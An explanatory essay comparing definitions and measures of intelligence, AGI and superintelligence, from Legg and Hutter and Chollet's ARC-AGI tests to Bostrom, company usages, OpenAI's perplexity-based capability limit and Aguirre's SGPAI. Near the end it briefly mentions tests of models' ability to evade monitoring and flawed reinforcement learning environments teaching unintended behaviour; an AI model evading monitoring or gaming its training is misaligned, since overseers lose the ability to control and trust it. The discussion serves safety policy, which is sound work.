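The learner scores four times as high as the specialist, whose perfect play adds only 0.004 to its total. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed.

The ranking depends on the language the programs are written in. If a language had the board game built in as a one-bit command but needed 3 and 4 bits for the two button games, the specialist would score 0.54 and the learner 0.21. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. They expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the language is simple, but they had no elegant way to choose the language.

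Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Confirming an environment's complexity would require ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter therefore present universal intelligence as a definition rather than a test. To test an agent, they suggest running it in a large sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

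The formula also contains no human threshold. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale because an IQ score only gives a person's position within a group, and a group of machines would change with every advance in technology. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every possible environment into account and that nobody could build, is at the top of their scale. They don't say where people would rank. They wonder whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. Using the measure to define AGI would require a pass mark. The obvious choice is a typical person's score, but no score on this measure can be calculated.

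*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but disputes the weighting, rejecting the appeal to Occam's razor. In the toy case, 99% of the available score comes from pressing buttons, which suggests why the weights matter so much. Someone who wants to know whether an AI could run a hospital cares about one extremely complicated environment, which would count for almost nothing in the score.

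In principle, an agent could also have high universal intelligence without learning anything. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments, because their definition considers only how well an agent performs.

### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it matters a great deal how a system acquired its skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

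Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at new tasks. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how valuable each one is. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the solution differs from anything the system could get from its starting knowledge and its practice problems.

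Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One learns quickly and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 1.67. The other learns slowly and needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 0.56. Both would get the same score on an ordinary test, but on Chollet's definition the quick learner is three times as intelligent. A system that could do the task from the outset would score close to zero, because the task would require almost no generalisation from it.

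The full definition measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to calculate exactly than universal intelligence. Its practical value is as a guide to designing fair tests, which should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, limit how much practice is possible, and list the knowledge they assume.

Chollet also thinks that a measure of general intelligence has to use people as its reference, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can do far more than run on the savannah, including climbing mountains and playing basketball, but could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. Generality is therefore always relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet argues that the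 range relevant to humans is the only one we can meaningfully assess at present.

Not everyone equates intelligence with efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, calls efficient learning a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter had argued in 2007 that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, however, while Chollet's formula counts information. Their own measure also tends to favor agents that learn from less information, since an agent that learns slowly in one of their environments usually misses rewards.

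### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which the same unstated rule turns the left grid into the right one. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the missing half of another pair. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or move one shape until it touches another. The tasks assume only knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

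ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and has since produced two successors. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Nobody could test every skill, so the foundation looks for what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In practice, then, AI has reached AGI when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This criterion avoids having to list the tasks that make up "most" work or "most" cognition, but the gap may also seem to have closed because the test designers have run out of ideas.

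| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles with several steps or rules | Games without instructions |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 8 minutes a completed game |
| Early AI scores | About 20% (2020) | Below 10% | 0.5% or less |
| Best score by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

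ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a square. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and carry out a plan. Early levels are easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

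The score depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people. For each level it is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. If people take 20 moves and an AI takes 40, the AI gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finishes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished it. For example, if four people finish in 10, 12, 20 and 40 moves, the baseline is the third-best result, 20.

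The reference group is therefore people who succeeded, which is a more demanding standard than the median person. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people in ten solved each one. Many games were solved by six or more, but a game that eight people in ten failed could still count as easy for humans.

The number of moves is also a narrow measure of efficiency. It captures some of the experience in Chollet's formula but none of the priors, and a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts the comparison with people as useful evidence but objects to treating human-like efficiency as the standard for good reasoning. A careful player might use three extra moves to check a theory that a luckier player assumed.

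### How AI overtook the tests

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. Making language models larger had barely helped, but scores rose when systems could adapt during the test, either by training briefly on each puzzle's examples or by reasoning at length before answering. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, language models without such reasoning scored zero on it. By June 2026, the best model scored 89%.

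*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers achieved some of this progress in the way Chollet had warned about. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few of the private puzzles would be truly new to the model. The foundation has indirect evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name.

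ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to prepare for, because its private games differ more from the public ones. The foundation also tried to keep human-designed strategies out of the harness. In early trials, one custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97% on a variant of one public game but left it at zero on another. The researchers who built the harness had seen only a few of the games, and their strategies evidently did not work on all the others.

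The test still remained difficult for AI models for less than six months. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, both models scored below 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found that definitions based on acquiring skills did not support the claim that AGI had arrived. The newer scores make that finding dated, because it relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%.

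ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not conclude that AGI has arrived, and repeats a warning from the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The warning is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, since one set of games can reveal a gap but cannot show that there are no others.

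The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. Unlike the tasks in its earlier tests, neither of these is easy for most people. If the next test is hard for people too, failing it would no longer show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to human-level generality as a goal. They argue that people are not general at all. Evolution made people good at the tasks they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better.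 The researchers therefore consider him good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

One proposal is to aim instead for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Progress is measured by how fast the system acquires new skills. An SAI need not be good at everything at once. Its proponents expect specialised systems, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, to outperform general ones, because time and computing power spent on one task are not available for another.

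Goldfeder and colleagues fault most rival definitions for being infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They call Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence infeasible partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method outperforms any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter had already replied that they do not weight all problems equally. A measure can also be useful for comparing two systems even if no system could achieve a perfect score.

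The charge of inconsistency is mainly about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, and Goldfeder and colleagues respond that such an adult isn't general. Calling the target "human-level AI" would remove the contradiction without changing the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues' more substantial complaint is that a target modelled on people leaves out valuable things that people can't do.

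Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "utility" undefined, so their definition of SAI leaves open which tasks count, as does OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work". They also don't specify how fast a system must learn, or whether to measure speed in hours, computing power or practice. For example, a system might master a board game overnight by playing itself ten million times, which is far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Chollet's formula would penalise it for that much practice, whereas a measure based on hours would not.

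Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk say their claim about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis and Musk argue that brains are general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because only the second takes the brain's limits into account.

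The other reply, which they attribute to Hendrycks and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues, is that human ability is the only example of generality we have. ARC Prize starts from the same premise, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president. Chollet accepts this premise and still agrees that people are specialised. Human ability can be a useful reference without being general in any absolute sense, because it proves that such a range of learning is possible and researchers can measure it.

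This seems a better argument for measuring AI against people than for making human performance the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human benchmarks as the target but accept them as a reference early in development. Their own definition requires an AI to be able to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Checking whether a system had done so on a particular task would require measuring how well people do it, much as ARC Prize did when it paid 486 people to play games.

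## Superintelligence: from Good and Bostrom to company usage

The idea of a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking is about thirty years older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is very demanding because the machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

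Good used the definition in his argument for an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. But the argument only requires a machine to surpass people at designing machines. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing AI but bad at writing poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could start the explosion.

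### Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2014

Nick Bostrom did the most to popularise the word "superintelligence", first in the 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* and then in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The two definitions are similar but differ in whom they compare the machine with.

| | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Any man, however clever | The best human brains | Humans |
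| Breadth | All intellectual activities | Practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Margin | Far surpasses | Much smarter | Greatly exceeds their cognitive performance |

The required margin over humans hardly changed, since "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" are about equally vague. Bostrom's *FAQ* (August 1998) already used "greatly outperforms". But the shift from being smart to performing well brings the definition a little closer to something a test could measure.

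The change in reference group matters more. Suppose that on a test in each field, the average adult scores 20 and the best expert scores 95. A system that scores 60 in every field has three times the average adult's score, so it arguably "greatly exceeds" humans, but it is still far below the best human brains. Bostrom probably didn't mean to set the threshold this low, since the book is about machines that could outwit all of us. Still, anyone who quotes the 2014 sentence on its own has to specify which humans the system is being compared with.

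Bostrom also changed position on whether a group can be superintelligent. The 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at some things, such as holding a conversation. The 2014 book makes room for groups by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. One of Bostrom's examples is a computer emulation of a brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
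- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system, including today's organisations, across many very general fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in something like the way people are smarter than other animals.

Speed superintelligence fits the definition least well. A copy of a human mind running at 10,000 times human speed could do more than four years of thinking in a four-hour afternoon, which is enough for a thesis. But it won't find a proof that the original person would never have found, however long they tried. Bostrom thinks this matters less in the long run, because each form of superintelligence could develop the technology to create the other two.

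In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers defined AI+ as AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any amount, and AI++ as AI that is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He used the terms to restate Good's argument in steps, from human-level AI to AI+ and from AI+ to AI++. The mouse comparison illustrates the size of the second margin but can't be used to measure it, because no test gives meaningful scores to both mice and humans.

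### The average person, the best expert and all of humanity

People often say that AI is "smarter than humans" without saying which of these they mean:

1. Better than the average person at nearly everything.
2. Better than the best expert in each field.
3. Better than humanity working together.

These thresholds are far apart. The average adult can't perform surgery, and even the best engineer can't design an airliner alone. Good's definition and Bostrom's from 1998 both use the best expert as the threshold. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* goes further and requires ASI to outperform large groups of experts, which is still some way short of outperforming humanity as a whole.

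A system at the expert threshold can get closer to the collective one by running faster and in more copies, without becoming smarter. Suppose 1,000 engineers take five years to develop an airliner, which is 5,000 years of work. A single AI as good as those engineers and 100 times as fast would need 50 years, and 100 copies of it would need six months. This assumes the work divides perfectly, which it never does.

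Another example is an AI that solves a famous mathematical problem after a century of failed attempts. This is no longer fanciful, since OpenAI's newest models have produced results on open problems, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). On that one problem, the AI has arguably passed all three thresholds. The average person might not understand the question, the best experts had failed to solve it, and their attempts were a joint effort of sorts because mathematicians build on each other's papers. The claim that the AI beat humanity is the weakest, since perhaps only a few hundred people had worked on the problem seriously, and the AI had probably learned from what they wrote.

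None of this shows that the AI is superintelligent. Machines passed the collective threshold in arithmetic long ago. If all eight billion people did one multiplication every ten seconds, they would do 800 million a second. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second is more than a million times faster. Bostrom says much the same about chess programs, which are not superintelligences because they are good only at chess.

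Mathematics is much broader than multiplication, and skill at it probably carries over to physics and programming. But it is an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check many proofs automatically, so a developer can let a model practise millions of times with reliable feedback. Developers cannot train a model this way to negotiate a peace treaty, so a famous proof by an AI is weak evidence that it has the "general wisdom and social skills" that Bostrom listed in 1998.

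### What campaigners and companies mean

In recent years, campaigners and companies have used "superintelligence" to mean quite different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has avoided the word in favour of "powerful AI".

| Use | Compared with | Breadth | Testable threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Partly, but the margin has no figure |
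| Meta's "personal superintelligence", July 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence", November 2025 | Not specified | Often a single field | No |
| Amodei's "powerful AI", October 2024 | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Partly, because some conditions have figures |

The non-profit Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. American lawmakers have also proposed a ban, in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

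The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition, though "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A prohibition on development would also require someone to judge whether a system will meet the definition before anyone has trained it, which a definition for philosophers doesn't require.

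Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's aim in an essay called *Personal Superintelligence*. It describes an AI that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. The essay gives no threshold for superintelligence, and an AI could do much of this without surpassing any human. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Taken literally, that is broader than either of Bostrom's definitions, but it doesn't specify which humans the AI must surpass or by how much.

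In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes the company's version of superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems. Suleyman deliberately gives up the breadth that every classic definition requires. One of the main examples is medical superintelligence. Microsoft had reported earlier in 2025 that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases. Doctors solved about 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. On Google DeepMind's grid, such a system would be narrow AI, however high its score.

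Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the most specific. Powerful AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so the comparison is looser than it sounds. Other conditions are easier to check:

- It can use everything a person working remotely would use, such as text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
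- It can work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people, slightly more than the full-time researchers UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. Each copy has to pass only the expert threshold, and only in most fields, but together they might come close to the collective threshold in research. Powerful AI is therefore a lower standard than Bostrom's superintelligence for a single copy, but possibly a higher one for the whole system.

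### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, treats superintelligence as a matter of degree, whereas all the uses above treat it as something a system either is or isn't. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The companies could relax the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

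Altman and Brockman would want limits even if the AI had exactly the right goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

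The reference group is a problem here too. If "human abilities" include what people can do with AI tools, every better model would make people more capable and so raise the limit on the next model. If they include only what people can do unaided, the limit would change very slowly.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has established that intelligence comes in amounts, so it is unclear whether "how much smarter" means anything. This objection applies less to definitions based on performance, because one can count the tasks at which AI beats people without measuring intelligence. But a definition that limits the margin by which AI beats people still needs some kind of scale.

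### Perplexity

The scale OpenAI suggests is perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

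Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. It is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the better one. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's essay. The last two columns below are conversions that assume natural logarithms.

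| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. On this view, good prediction requires understanding. For example, working out what a computer program is for helps a model guess the program's next line.

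OpenAI's scores have recently been improving much faster, though the differences in the table look small. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

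Perplexity lacks a human baseline, which limits its use as a measure of how far AI exceeds people. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Giving people the same test wouldn't help much. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predicted the next token worse than even a small version of GPT-3, so by this measure AI was superhuman before ChatGPT existed. A perplexity limit would have to be based on what models with a given perplexity can do, which researchers learn only after training them.

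### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

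| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs. Mowshowitz (2026) likes the proposal better but makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

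In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit would miss. Among 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. So if companies had stopped improving perplexity, progress might have continued at about half its usual speed (the 95% range is 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this estimate applies directly to the leading companies, because under a real limit they would presumably put more effort into the kinds of training it didn't cover. Half may therefore be too low.

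Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan argues a company could, with almost no effort, change its training so that its loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

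The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses. OpenAI, for example, measured its models on code from its own codebase. *Paloma* (Magnusson et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark with 546 kinds of English text and code so that researchers would not have to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to the others. The choice of text may matter less than this suggests, since Ivanov got similar results with web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection. A shared test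 set and a correction for differences in tokenization would solve much of the problem, but they wouldn't answer any of Kaplan's three objections.

Kaplan would track loss alongside capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. None of these figures measures how much smarter than people a model is. The test of evading monitoring is probably closest to what Altman and Brockman are worried about, because it tests the model directly against the people and tools meant to monitor it.

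## Superhuman general-purpose AI: Aguirre's term and its successor

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a limit based on computation in November 2023, three years before OpenAI proposed one based on perplexity. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later organised the Statement on Superintelligence. His essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), which he revised more than once, argued that companies should not build what he called superhuman general-purpose AI (SGPAI).

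The essay's introduction describes SGPAI as general-purpose systems that are "simultaneously as good or better than humans across nearly all tasks". The summary at the top describes a stronger system, one that is as unbeatable by humans at cognitive tasks in general as AI already is in certain domains.

Suppose a system matches people at 97 tasks out of 100 and is worse at the other three. It meets the introduction's wording, because "as good" is enough and 97 out of 100 is presumably "nearly all". Yet it isn't superhuman at anything, despite the name. It also falls far short of the summary's example of the best chess programs, which beat people.

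Aguirre probably didn't think AI would ever exactly match people. He expected the first systems at expert level to do many things far better than people and nearly everything faster. The rest of the essay also suggests a higher standard than the sentence in the introduction does. He places SGPAI above both "human-competitive" AI, which matches typical people, and "expert-competitive" AI, which beats typical people at many tasks and experts at some.

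"Simultaneously" excludes a collection of separate systems that each excel at one task. In 2023 one program could beat everyone at chess and another could win drone races, but no single system could do both and also write a decent essay. Such a collection might qualify under OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems". But "simultaneously" doesn't define what counts as one system, and Aguirre thought that enough narrow networks, carefully connected, might amount to SGPAI.

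"Nearly all" leaves room for a few gaps, which Aguirre expected to be niche or abstract. He gave no figure and no list of required tasks. The imaginary system's three weak tasks could be wine tasting, stand-up comedy and writing sonnets, or they could include learning from experience, which would hold it back in almost any job.

Aguirre used a third wording in a March 2024 talk and a fourth in the 2025 version of the essay.

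| Wording | Compared with | Performance threshold | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, introduction | Humans | As good or better | Nearly all tasks |
| Essay, summary | Humans | Better, as in the games AI already dominates | Cognitive tasks in general |
| Talk, March 2024 | The best human experts | Better | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Essay, March 2025 | Top human experts | As good or better | Essentially all human cognitive tasks, plus learning new skills and applying abilities in new domains |

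In the talk *Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development*, Aguirre treated SGPAI, superintelligence and AGI as three names for the same thing. A year later he separated superintelligence from the other two.

### Why Aguirre wanted another term

In a footnote to the essay, Aguirre explained that the name SGPAI separates generality from capability. He wrote that general-purpose AI had already arrived with systems such as GPT-4, so the open question was how capable it would become. Adjectives such as "human-competitive" and "superhuman" could mark the levels, an approach he compared to the Levels of AGI grid. He saw no reason to expect a sudden step to something different that would deserve the name AGI.

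The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) is more critical of the phrase "general-purpose AI". She writes that ChatGPT was already clearly general in some meaningful way in 2022, but that people coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" for what existed and continued to treat AGI as something else.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre raises two objections to the idea of "human-level" AI. He argues that people differ so much at any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level, and that intelligence has many dimensions, across which AI's performance is uneven.

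The definition of SGPAI addresses the second objection, because a system has to reach the standard on nearly every task. But "as good or better than humans" is as unclear as "human-level" about which humans are meant. Only the later wordings resolve this first objection, by specifying the best experts.

The term also suited a limit on computation. If AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which it becomes AGI, someone has to choose where to stop. Aguirre thought a limit on capability would be hard to define and enforce. Computation had been a good proxy for capability, inspectors could count it, and it depended on scarce chips from a handful of companies. GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 operations to train, and he suggested this number might mark the border between human-competitive and superhuman AI.

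Aguirre's own forecasts weaken that link. His essay lists 14 abilities, such as planning, memory and reasoning, in which AI was still well below people. For each, he estimated the chance that AI would reach a high human level through larger models alone, through larger models combined with other known techniques, or only through new techniques. He thought the combination was the most likely route for ten of the 14. For learning and memory, he gave it 75% and larger models alone only 5%. Some of those known techniques may need little extra computation, so a limit on computation might not stop them.

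### From SGPAI to "full" AGI

In March 2025 Aguirre published a longer version, *Keep the Future Human*, which mostly uses the terms AGI and superintelligence and retains SGPAI as a synonym for "full" AGI. Its introduction keeps the old "simultaneously" sentence, but the chapter on definitions sets the higher standard in the last row of the table above. Aguirre points out that no human meets this standard. He asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, combined into one person who speaks 100 languages, never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

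The two lower levels become "weak" and "partial" AGI. In 2025, *Keep the Future Human* gave Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 as examples of weak AGI, and said that o3 with suitable tools might be partial AGI, at least in mathematics, programming and some sciences. Superintelligence is now a separate level above full AGI and must outperform the combined expertise of humanity. Full AGI therefore already requires about as much as Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, except that it doesn't have to outperform humans by a wide margin.

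### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Keep the Future Human, the 2025 version, also redefines AGI to match its initials, as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (broad scope and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems with all three, and that a system with only two should be easier to manage, though still not safe by default.

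| Missing property | What the system is like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Acts alone on many kinds of task, but not at expert level | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant |
| Generality | Acts alone and does one job well | A self-driving car |
| Autonomy | Gives expert answers in many fields but does not act | An "oracle" that only answers questions |

Aguirre wants the law to use this distinction. Developers of a system that is strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and executives could face personal penalties. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive. Before training a system with all three properties, a company would also need a national authority to approve its safety plan.

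An appendix by Aguirre says what counts as "strong":

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It is also strong if someone could easily make the system do so. Trading bots qualify and GPT-4 does not.
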